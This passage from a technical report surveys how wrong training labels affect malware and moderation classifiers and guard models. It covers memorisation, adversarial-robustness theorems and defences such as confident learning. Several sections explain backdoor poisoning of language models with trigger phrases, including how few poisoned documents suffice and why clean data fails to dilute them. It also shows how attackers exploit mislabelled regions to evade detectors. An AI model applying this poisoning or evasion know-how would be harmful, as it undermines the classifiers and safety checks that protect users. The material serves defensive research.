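Suppose that 5% of the malware in a training set belongs to a new family, and that the antivirus engines miss 90% of that family but label every other file correctly, so that 4.5% of the malware is mislabelled. If those errors were spread randomly across the malware, the classifier would flag files that are at least 52.4% likely to be malicious, which is close to the 50% threshold it would have with correct labels. But the errors all fall on one family. A typical member is certainly malicious, so *p*(*x*) = 1,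 and the formula gives it a score of 0.1. The classifier lets it through with some confidence, because it has learned from the engines' errors that files like it are usually benign.

More data of the same kind would only bring the score closer to 10%. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either, because the ranking is wrong. A file that is certainly malicious scores 10%, while an ordinary file with a one-in-five chance of being malicious scores 20%. To catch the new family, the operator would have to flag every file with at least a 10% chance of being malicious.

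Blind spots can also produce false alarms. Some engines flagged Zhu and colleagues' harmless obfuscated programs, and a classifier trained on those engines' verdicts could learn to treat obfuscation as proof of malice.

The classifier can learn a blind spot, however, only if its inputs distinguish the mislabelled items from the rest. If the new family looks like older malware in the 2,568 numbers that describe a file, its wrong labels are mixed with many more correct ones. The classifier then scores all malware at about 95% and catches files that its labellers missed. This is the best case for training on imperfect labels. It does happen, but probably less often with antivirus labels than one would like, because engines and classifiers examine many of the same properties of a file.

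### Fitting the pattern before the errors

The formula describes a classifier that learns the average label among similar examples. A large neural network can also fit every training label individually, including the wrong ones. Belkin (2021) calls this interpolation in *Fit without fear*. Two earlier studies of image classifiers showed how closely networks can fit wrong labels and when in training they do so.

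In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with random ones and trained several networks on them without changing any training settings. A network with 1.6 million adjustable parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and scored about 86% to 89% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.20% of the random training labels.

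The team also ran tests in which they corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly however many labels were corrupted, but their errors on the test images rose steadily as the share of corrupted labels grew. A perfect score on the training set therefore doesn't show that the labels are right. The results also show that a network can memorise many wrong labels and still learn something useful from the correct ones.

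In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) assigned random labels to between 20% and 80% of the examples in CIFAR10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After each stage of training, they measured the network's accuracy on the noisy training labels and on separate examples with clean labels. Accuracy on the clean examples peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as the network fitted the wrong ones.

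The likely reason is that correct labels reinforce each other. Thousands of cat images labeled "cat" all push the parameters in a similar direction, while a cat labeled "truck" pushes against them almost alone. In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 copies of a network, each for a single pass over the data and from a different random starting point. With real labels, the copies tended to get the same examples right and the same ones wrong, which suggests they had all learned the same simple patterns. With random data, easy and hard examples differed much less.

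Because the network learns correct patterns first, engineers can limit the damage by stopping training before it memorises the wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues also found that some training techniques slow memorisation without much loss of accuracy on real data. The most effective was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. This protection applies to scattered errors. But if every file in a new malware family is labelled "benign", the errors form a consistent pattern, and a network could well learn it as early as any correct one.

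### Memorisation in language models

Language models can also learn the correct rule before they memorise wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. By training step 4,000, a model gave the correct answer to nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers in its training data. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

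The models also kept computing the correct answer after they had memorised the wrong one. Du and colleagues decoded a predicted answer from each of the model's four layers on the mislabelled sums. At the third layer, the first digit matched the correct answer about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. At the last layer, it matched the memorised answer almost every time. Memorisation seems to change the answer late in the computation and leave the underlying rule in place, which would explain why it did so little harm to accuracy on new sums.

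This is a favourable setting because addition, unlike hate speech, has an exact rule that accounts for every correct label, and because the noise rate was low. The order of learning can also be different. Du and colleagues mention "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training data and learns the general rule only much later.

Most security and moderation teams fine-tune a language model, which means they take one already trained on a large body of text and continue training it on their own labelled examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three models on Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. The table gives their accuracy on a clean test set after some of the training labels were randomly flipped.

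| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

For equal error rates, the formula predicts that the 50% boundary should not move. The models' results are fairly close to that prediction with 20% of the labels flipped, but mostly far from it with 40%. At 40%, a clearly positive review should get a score of 60% and a clearly negative one 40%, so a modest error in estimating the scores is enough to push many reviews across the boundary. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. Spelling mistakes in the reviews themselves were nearly harmless, and no model lost more than half a point.

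Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters is not a dependable defence against wrong labels, because experiments conflict on whether it helps. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 experiment in which methods of this kind held up better against noise than methods that update the whole model. The explanation offered was that fewer trainable parameters leave less room to memorise errors. But in the paper's own comparison on GPT-2 with 40% of labels flipped, training the added parameters gave 73.9% accuracy and updating the whole model gave 75.5%.

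### A guard model with flipped labels

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) contains the most relevant test for content moderation. Na built LeanGuard, a guard model, by fine-tuning an existing text model with 395 million parameters on 127,465 examples. Guard models are classifiers that screen a language model's prompts or outputs. LeanGuard classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Na flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels at random, retrained the model each time, and measured its average F1 over the three tasks on public test sets. He did the same with T5, a smaller model with 220 million parameters that outputs its labels as text.

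| Model | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Change per 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 | −0.81 |
| T5 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 | −1.55 |

LeanGuard lost only about 2.5 points when nearly a third of its added labels were wrong. With 10% flipped, it still matched GuardReasoner-1B, which scored 82.05 in Na's tests. GuardReasoner-1B is a larger guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

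Two features of the set-up probably help. The flips were equally likely in both directions, and in that case the boundary should not move. The model was also trained for only one pass over the data, so it saw each wrong label once and had little opportunity to memorise it. Na makes a similar point, citing earlier work on early learning.

Khan and Misri fine-tuned the same underlying model with four passes over only 2,818 messages. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered their model's accuracy by 3.4 points and LeanGuard's F1 by 1.5 points. This fits the idea that noise does less harm with more data and fewer passes, although the two experiments also differ in their tasks and measures.

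Na's broader conclusion that a heavier reasoning guard is not more robust has less support for label noise, because he did not train a reasoning guard on flipped labels. The noise test also does not show why LeanGuard beat T5, because the two differ in size, earlier training and how they give a verdict. Each noise curve comes from a single training run. Three runs of LeanGuard with unflipped labels varied by about 0.26 points, which is small compared with the total loss but not compared with the difference between neighbouring columns.

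F1 is also limited because it depends on one threshold. Guard models usually have to run at a very low false-positive rate. Na reports that LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful items when it flags 1% of harmless ones, but he measured this only for a model trained on unflipped labels. Label noise could reduce performance more at that rate than at the usual threshold, since the result depends on the ranking of a few high-scoring items.

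### What random flips cannot show

Researchers use random flips because they are easy to make and their rate is known exactly. But random flips are also the easiest kind of error for a classifier to overcome. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, about 90% of the labels remain correct for every topic, writing style and type of attack. Suppose instead that harmful requests disguised as fiction make up 10% of the training set, and raters label them all harmless. The noise rate is still 10%, but the classifier learns that disguised requests are harmless because every label on them is wrong.

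LeanGuard's loss of 0.81 points per 10% therefore says nothing about how it would cope with errors of that kind.

In experiments, label errors that are less random reduce accuracy more. Khan and Misri repeated their comparison with a simple classifier based on word and character counts. Accuracy fell by 19.5 points when they replaced 40% of the labels with random wrong options, and by 35.1 points when they always used the option most easily confused with the right one. With twelve options, random errors give each wrong option less than 4% of the labels for a given topic, far below the right option's 60%. If the errors all go to one wrong option, that option has 40%. Khan and Misri chose the easily confused options partly by looking at their test items, which may exaggerate the difference.

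Even these errors were only partly systematic. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study which found that BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

Malware researchers could run a more realistic test, because antivirus verdicts improve with time. They could train one classifier on the verdicts from the day each file was uploaded and another on the verdicts for the same files 90 days later, then test both on files whose class an analyst has confirmed. The difference between their results would measure the effect of the errors that engines actually make on new malware. Joyce and colleagues already collected both sets of verdicts for EMBER2024, so most of the remaining work would be the analysts' review of the test files.

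## How wrong labels help an attacker

To get malware past a classifier, an attacker often starts with a file that the classifier flags and looks for a small change that makes it pass. The changed file is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Even classifiers trained on perfect labels are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but wrong labels, including honest mistakes, can add many more vulnerabilities. An attacker may also plant wrong labels.

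Accidental labelling errors matter most if the classifier interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. It then misclassifies every mislabelled example and usually the inputs in a small region around each one.

### Mislabelled points on a line

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each file, and all the files are malicious. A training set has 1,000 of them, scattered at random, and 5% are wrongly labelled "benign". A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new file the label of the closest training example. It interpolates, meaning it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour.

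The 50 wrong examples are on average 0.02 apart, so a typical file is about 0.01 from the nearest wrong example. Around each wrong example, the classifier mislabels files in a stretch of the line about 0.001 long. Together these stretches cover 5% of the line, so the classifier gets about 5% of new files wrong. The table shows what happens if the training set grows while the noise rate stays at 5%. The last column gives the share of files that pass if an attacker can move each one by up to 0.001.

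| Training examples | Wrong labels | Average distance to a wrong example | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.01 | 5% | about 14% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 5% | about 65% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 5% | almost 100% |

The ordinary error stays the same because the wrong stretches get shorter as they become more numerous. But they also get closer together, until every file has one within reach. An ordinary test would not reveal this, and neither would random changes, since a file moved by a random amount still has about a 5% chance of passing. To do better than that, the attacker has to move the file towards a wrong example.

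Wrong labels help an attacker when the classifier fits them exactly. A classifier that took a majority vote among the 25 nearest training examples would err only where at least 13 of them were mislabeled. With 5% random noise, the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

### Three theorems and their assumptions

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved a more general version of this result in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018). They assumed two classes, inputs spread throughout a bounded region, and some chance of a wrong label at every point there. They also assumed that the classifier interpolates and is consistent, meaning that its decisions approach those of the best possible classifier as the training set grows.

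The nearest-neighbour rule is not consistent, since its error stays at 5% in the example above. Belkin and colleagues built a consistent interpolating rule. It averages the labels of several neighbours, with weights that grow without limit as the distance approaches zero, so a single wrong label changes the answer only for inputs very close to the mislabelled example. As the data grows, the total size of the wrong regions shrinks to zero, but every possible input ends up arbitrarily close to one. This could explain why random noise in the inputs rarely fools neural networks while a targeted search fools them easily. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

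Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, made stronger assumptions about the data to calculate how many training examples are enough to make an interpolating classifier, one that fits every training label, vulnerable. Their theorem assumes that much of the data falls into a limited number of small balls, each containing inputs of only one class and a reasonable share of the data, and that every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. Once the training set is large enough to put a wrong label in every ball, every input in a ball is within one ball's width of a mislabelled example. With 100 balls that each hold 0.9% of the data and a noise rate of 5%, their formula shows that about 20,500 examples are enough for a 99% chance that any interpolating classifier is vulnerable on at least 90% of inputs.

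Real data may not fall into such tidy balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that assumption with a covering argument, which is easiest to follow on the line:

1. Cut the line into 100 pieces, each 0.01 long. An attacker who can move a file by 0.01 can reach any other point in the same piece.
2. A training example has a 1% chance of falling in a given piece and a 5% chance of having a wrong label, so the chance of both is 0.05%.
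3. With 20,000 training examples, the chance that a given piece contains no wrong example is 0.9995 to the power of 20,000, or about 0.005%.
4. The chance that at least one of the 100 pieces has no wrong example is at most 100 times that, or about 0.5%.

So there is at least a 99.5% chance that the attacker can move every file onto a mislabelled example. Real data complicates the argument, because some pieces contain few inputs and others contain both classes. In a mixed piece, the only wrong example nearby may be a harmless file labelled "malicious", which is no use to someone trying to hide malware. The general proof therefore relies on pieces that hold enough inputs of one class, and it guarantees less. It requires

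*m* ≥ (8*N* / μη) × ln(2*N* / δ)

where *m* is the number of training examples, *N* the number of pieces, μ the share of all inputs that fall in the region they cover, η the noise rate, and δ the permitted chance of failure. If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ an attacker can fool any interpolating classifier on at least μ/4 of all inputs. For the line, with δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 158,000 examples, roughly eight times the number in the direct calculation.

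### Why the theorems do not explain neural networks

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe an input. If 100 pieces cover a line, it takes 10,000 to cover a square and 10²⁰ to cover a space of ten measurements. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 measurements, one for each pixel. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that their theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to explain an effect that appears in experiments with 50,000.

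Sanyal and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect a network's error under attack by training it on MNIST with some of the labels randomized. As they increased the share of random labels, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary test error grew much more slowly. In a simpler test, they trained networks on noisy copies of one image of a "0" and one of a "1". At some noise rates, the error under attack rose considerably while the ordinary error stayed close to zero.

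Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in a trained network's internal representations, as the theory predicts.

A better proof of the same kind would not close the gap between the theorem and real networks. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which the inputs lie so far apart on a high-dimensional sphere that a classifier can fit every wrong label by making a tiny exception around it. The classifier stays robust even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Real networks seem to be less robust, perhaps because each wrong label changes their predictions over a much larger area. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, without proof, that simple networks become vulnerable with far less data than the theorem needs.

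Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied models that predict a quantity instead of a class. They proved limits on the robustness of every interpolating method, meaning one that fits its training data exactly or nearly so. If an attacker can change inputs by a fixed amount, more training data can make such a method less robust because the fitted curve becomes spikier. They call this effect a "curse of sample size". More measurements per input ease the problem because the examples are then farther apart.

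In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, with 80 training points, a smooth method and a method that fitted every point exactly had similar errors before the attack, at 0.072 and 0.093. When the attacker could shift each input by 0.05, the smooth method's error rose to 0.158 and the other's rose to 0.827. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports the same harm from overfitting and attributes it to fitting noise, since it occurs even if the true function is robust. Peng and Yang also found that a method that fits the data loosely enough loses no robustness, up to a constant factor.

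### Human mistakes and robust training

All three classification theorems assume that wrong labels can occur anywhere, and the two that give figures assume that they are equally likely everywhere. Human mistakes don't fit these assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of images in 100 classes, using the majority vote of three human raters as the label for each image. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. The networks fitted all the wrong labels, but on both datasets they were less vulnerable than networks trained with the same share of random errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

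The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal found that the mislabelled images were less like the rest of the training data than the average image was, which left few ordinary images with a mislabelled one nearby.

This is only partly reassuring for malware. Antivirus errors also cluster, often on new families, so by the same reasoning they should have little effect on the detection of most older malware. But a classifier that has learned to call a whole family benign will accept unmodified files from that family. One such blind spot could be more useful to an attacker than thousands of scattered weak points, because it is easier to find and keeps working for every file of the same type.

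Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a network on inputs altered to fool its current version. It also makes wrong labels harder to memorise, because the network must give the same answer throughout a region around each example. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A normally trained network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random.

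The training set had at least 50,000 images, so more than 6,000 of the random labels must have been wrong, which means the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them. Another drawback of adversarial training is that it can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare one with the right label. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell from 95.25% with normal training to 92.77% with adversarial training against small changes and 81.62% against larger ones. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of this loss to rare images that the network no longer learned. In security data, such rare examples may be the first samples of a new attack.

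Stopping training early also helps. In the test with noisy copies of two digits, the network had separated the correctly labelled images by the 20th training step. By the 160th, it had fitted the wrong labels too and had far more adversarial examples. But clean labels alone would not make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues argue that ordinary training also favours overly simple boundaries between classes, which run close to many inputs whether or not the labels are correct.

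### Small changes to files and posts

The experiments on classifiers used images, for which a small change means a slight adjustment to each pixel. This definition doesn't carry over well to malware, where the limit on the attacker is that the program must still work. An attacker can add a large block of unused data to a file, which alters many of the numbers that describe it without changing what the program does. Changing a single byte of the working code may stop the program running.

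Posts have a similar problem, because a simple count of changed characters doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Replacing one letter of a slur changes very little for a reader but may produce a word the classifier has never seen. Adding "not" to a sentence is also a small edit, and it can reverse the meaning. A useful measure of distance between posts would have to reflect what readers understand.

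The covering argument also applies to inputs other than images, provided they can be divided into pieces within which the attacker can turn any input into any other. All the working variants of a ransomware program could then form one piece. That would make the number of pieces far smaller than a grid over 2,568 measurements suggests, and a single mislabelled variant could help an attacker get the others past the classifier. But this assumes that the attacker can find the mislabelled variant and produce something the classifier treats like it. Obfuscation tools give attackers some ability to do the latter, though nobody knows how much of a typical dataset they could imitate this way.

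The theorems also apply only to classifiers that fit their training labels, as large networks and sufficiently deep decision trees can. A guard model trained on each example only once, as LeanGuard was, probably fits far fewer of its wrong labels. For text and malware, then, the theory gives a plausible account of how label errors help an attacker, and a reason not to train until the model fits every label. It doesn't predict how often such attacks would succeed.

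### Who can plant wrong labels

Label poisoning means deliberately corrupting training labels. Paleka and Sanyal showed that, for interpolating classifiers, an attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel gains surprisingly little over mislabeling at random. Random errors make at least half as many inputs vulnerable as the worst possible choice of wrong labels, provided that the randomly mislabeled training set is slightly larger and the later attack can change inputs by twice as much. An attacker who can corrupt labels only at random could therefore still make a classifier easier to evade.

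How easily an attacker can introduce wrong labels depends on where the labels come from. If a platform trains on user reports, a group of accounts can submit false ones. Security companies exchange lists of malicious files and addresses, known as threat feeds, and a false entry can reach every classifier trained on the list. The attacker may not need access to the dataset. Under the EMBER2024 rule, for example, malware that no antivirus product detects for 90 days gets the label "benign".

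Crowd work gives an attacker a few votes among many. Suppose that 10% of raters are working for an attacker and that three randomly chosen raters label each post. The chance that at least two of the three belong to the attacker is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. With a single rater per post, the attacker would control 10% of the labels, so the vote helps. It helps less on contested posts, where the two honest raters may disagree and leave the decision to the third.

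Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of such infiltration less than that of planting text on the public web. The experiments below measure the damage poisoned data does once it is in the training set, not how often attackers get it there.

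### Flipped labels in malware classifiers

In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) compared ten kinds of classifier on 8,054 Windows malware files from seven families. They randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family and retrained the classifiers each time. Most classifiers used how often different machine instructions appeared in each file, while three image-recognition networks used a picture made from the instructions.

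Eight of the ten reached an accuracy of about 96% or more on unflipped labels, but they responded very differently to the flips:

- **Support vector machine.** This classifier looks for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. Its accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong, and collapsed after 70%.
- **Multilayer perceptron.** This is a simple neural network. It did slightly better than the support vector machine at every level and was the best overall.
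- **Gradient boosting.** This method adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The basic version held up about as well as the simple network, but two faster variants, XGBoost and LightGBM, did not.
- **Random forest.** It was among the most accurate on clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost in a straight line up to 60%.

The support vector machine could do so well with more than half its labels randomly flipped because the flips were spread across seven classes, as they were across Khan and Misri's twelve options. With 60% flipped, the right family keeps 40% of the labels and each wrong one gets about 10%. At 80%, the shares are 20% and about 13%, and the imbalance between families probably makes matters worse, since the largest has 4,360 files and the smallest has 53. These figures don't apply to a detector that separates malware from harmless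 files, which the comparison didn't include, because a two-class classifier can't work when more than half its labels are randomly flipped.

The paper is also inconsistent about which labels were flipped. Its introduction mentions the test set, but its method section describes flipped training labels. Only the latter is consistent with accuracy staying high when most labels are wrong.

An earlier experiment produced a different ranking. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023) did compare malware with harmless files, and reported that decision trees and random forests were the most robust when 10% of the training labels were flipped. The two experiments used different data, classes and settings, so neither gives a security team much reason to choose one type of classifier over another.

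The damage from flipped labels also depends on which labels the attacker flips. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes random flips, which lower accuracy in general, from targeted flips, which cause errors on one class. In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022), changing labels only from malicious to benign increased missed malware much more than false alarms. The formula for one-sided errors predicts this result. Lowering the threshold can partly undo it, unless the attacker concentrates the flips on one malware family.

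Neural networks generally seem harder to damage with label flips than some older methods. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments where a few chosen flips greatly increased the errors of support vector machines and logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted measurements. For networks, they cite work where chosen flips lowered test accuracy about as much as random ones on some datasets.

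Test accuracy can stay high even when an attack succeeds. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only if the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Bhargava and Stamp describe FLIP, an attack that created backdoors in image classifiers by changing only labels, and few of them, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Backdoors can also affect security work directly. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrated a language model that misclassified security alerts after training on poisoned data.

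### Does clean data dilute the poison?

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a few poisoned examples lose their effect on a language model when the training set is large enough. Their main experiments used poisoned documents, not wrong class labels. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise.

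The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

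Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. This test is closer to training a guard model, since refusing a request resembles classifying it as harmful. But each poisoned example contained a full answer to the request instead of a changed label.

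Dilution probably fails here because a classifier's score depends on the labels of similar training examples. If an attacker flips labels on ordinary files, adding clean files of the same type lowers the share of wrong labels among them and weakens the attack. A rare trigger appears in no clean example, so every training example that contains it is poisoned, however large the rest of the dataset. Clean data should therefore dilute scattered label flips but not flips tied to a trigger, though Souly and colleagues did not test this on labels.

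Later work limits the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex backdoor on a model with 4 billion parameters. Neither 2,500 nor 50,000 poisoned documents had much effect. After the last stage of training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. With 500,000 documents, it worked on 20%. These figures come from a single run per setting, but the gap between 250 and 50,000 documents is too large to dismiss. Souly and colleagues had already asked whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

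Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German if a certain name appeared. As the poisoned share of a fixed-size training set increased, the backdoor grew stronger and then weaker, probably because the model needs ordinary examples to learn to answer in German only when the name appears.

The backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one model trained with 100,000 clean examples, it worked with 500 poisoned examples and failed with 400. The minimum seems to depend on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each adjustment. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the backdoor worked at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training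 Data Poisoning* (2026) also describes scaling that differs between regimes. A fixed count is therefore a reasonable warning for simple backdoors, but 250 isn't a universal threshold.

### What defences guarantee

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences by when they act. Before training, engineers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour examples that seem reliable or limit the influence of the others. After training, they can use a small clean dataset to look for signs of a backdoor, block inputs that seem to contain a trigger, or train the unwanted behaviour away.

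Most of these methods reduce the damage in experiments but don't guarantee protection against untested attacks. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed comparing each training example with its nearest neighbours and relabelling the suspicious ones. This would correct almost every random error on the line at the start of this section. It would miss an attacker who had flipped all the labels in a small area, just as Flood and colleagues' comparison of neighbours missed the mislabelled DNS requests. It could also relabel a new attack as harmless if it resembled harmless files.

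Engineers can guarantee a limit on the effect of changed labels by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one classifier on each, and taking a majority vote. A changed label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose there are 100 parts, and 80 of the 100 classifiers vote that a file is malicious. An attacker who changes 29 labels can reduce that to 51 at worst, which is still a majority. This holds whichever labels the attacker picks, provided that changing a label doesn't move other examples into different parts.

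Such a guarantee against 250 changed labels would require splitting the training data into more than 500 parts, even for a file on which every classifier agreed. In a dataset the size of EMBER2024, each part would have about 6,400 files, and a malware family with 200 files would be missing from most of them. The guarantee also covers only changes to the labels, so if the original labels led to a wrong verdict, the vote will preserve it.

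Researchers disagree about whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor from a language model. Souly and colleagues found that this training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* describes the method as insufficient because backdoors can persist.

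Defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples in advance, while the defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model before using it. But a good score on a clean test set doesn't rule out a backdoor. If none of the test examples contains the trigger, a classifier with a backdoor can score as well as one without.

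## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Analysts can't check every label in a large dataset, so researchers use a classifier to pick out labels that look wrong, or change the training method so that wrong labels do less damage. Both approaches can work well on random errors, but they are much less reliable on systematic errors and can make a classifier worse at recognising rare attacks.

### Confident learning

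Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained without that example. Northcutt and colleagues used it to search for wrong test labels, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MalWhiteout*, applied it to Android apps. With two classes, malicious and benign, it has four steps:

1. **Score each file.** Divide the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them, use it to score the fifth, and repeat until every file has a score. A classifier that had trained on the file might have memorised its wrong label.
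2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "malicious" is the average malicious probability among the files recorded as malicious. The threshold for "benign" is the average benign probability among the files recorded as benign.
3. **Count the files.** A file that reaches the threshold for a class counts as a likely member of it, whatever its label. Leave out any file that reaches neither threshold.
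4. **Remove or relabel the suspects.** These are mostly files whose likely class differs from their label.

Suppose the thresholds are 80% for malicious and 70% for benign. A file recorded as benign but with a malicious probability of 85% counts as likely malicious, so its label is suspect. A file with a malicious probability of 75% reaches neither threshold, because its benign probability is only 25%. Wang and colleagues illustrate the count with 200 files:

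| | Likely malicious | Likely benign |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded "malicious" | 90 | 10 |
| Recorded "benign" | 20 | 80 |

The 30 suspect labels (the 10 and the 20) are 15% of the total. The table also gives estimates of the two error rates in the formula for random errors. Of the 110 files that are probably malicious, 20 are labeled "benign", so *a* is about 18%. Of the 90 that are probably benign, 10 are labeled "malicious", so *b* is about 11%.

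Each class has its own threshold because classifiers are often less confident about rare classes. If the average probability for a rare malware family is 40%, a file needs a probability of at least 40% to count as a likely member. If the threshold were 80% for every class, hardly any files would count as likely members of that family.

The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and it doesn't need a set of files with trustworthy labels. But a mismatch between label and prediction can also mean the classifier is wrong. On a contested post, both may be reasonable, with the recorded label reflecting the less common view.

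### Removing or relabelling the suspects

Removing a suspect example loses some data. Relabelling keeps the example, but adds an error if the original label was right. With two classes, relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the suspect labels are wrong.

Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 11,594 Android apps, about half of them malicious. They then ran confident learning twice, each time with a different existing malware detector. Of the 989 apps that both runs flagged, 969 (98%) had wrong labels, compared with 170 (34%) of the 500 apps that only one run flagged.

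Flipping every suspect label would have reduced the number of wrong labels from about 1,159 to 370. Flipping only the labels that both runs flagged would have left about 210, because it would have avoided flipping 330 correct labels while missing 170 real errors.

Wang and colleagues' tool, MalWhiteout, combines several detectors and uses relationships between apps, since a malicious developer often releases several similar ones. When up to 30% of labels were wrong, it classified labels as right or wrong with over 94% accuracy, and its F1 for finding wrong labels was over 91%. If an engineer flips every label the tool flags, the only wrong labels left are the ones it misclassified, so an accuracy of 94% would cut the share of wrong labels from 30% to 6%.

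### Loss correction

Loss correction changes how the training program uses the labels without changing the labels themselves. During training, the program calculates the loss, a measure of how far each prediction is from the recorded label, and adjusts the classifier to reduce it. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. If the classifier gives a file a 99% probability of being malicious and the label is "benign", the loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If that label is wrong, the high loss causes a large adjustment in the wrong direction.

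With loss correction, the program uses a noise table, which holds the error rates *a* and *b*, to convert the network's estimate *p* into the probability of seeing each *label*. For two classes, it applies the formula for random errors. With *a* = 0.18, *b* = 0.11 and *p* = 0.99, the probability of a "malicious" label is 81% and the probability of a "benign" label is 19%. If a malicious file is wrongly labeled "benign", its loss falls from 4.6 to −ln(0.19), or 1.7. The network can keep *p* high for that file because the table allows for some malicious files with "benign" labels. After training, engineers discard the table and use *p* directly. If the table is right and there is enough data, *p* approaches the true share of malicious files, which undoes the distortion caused by random errors.

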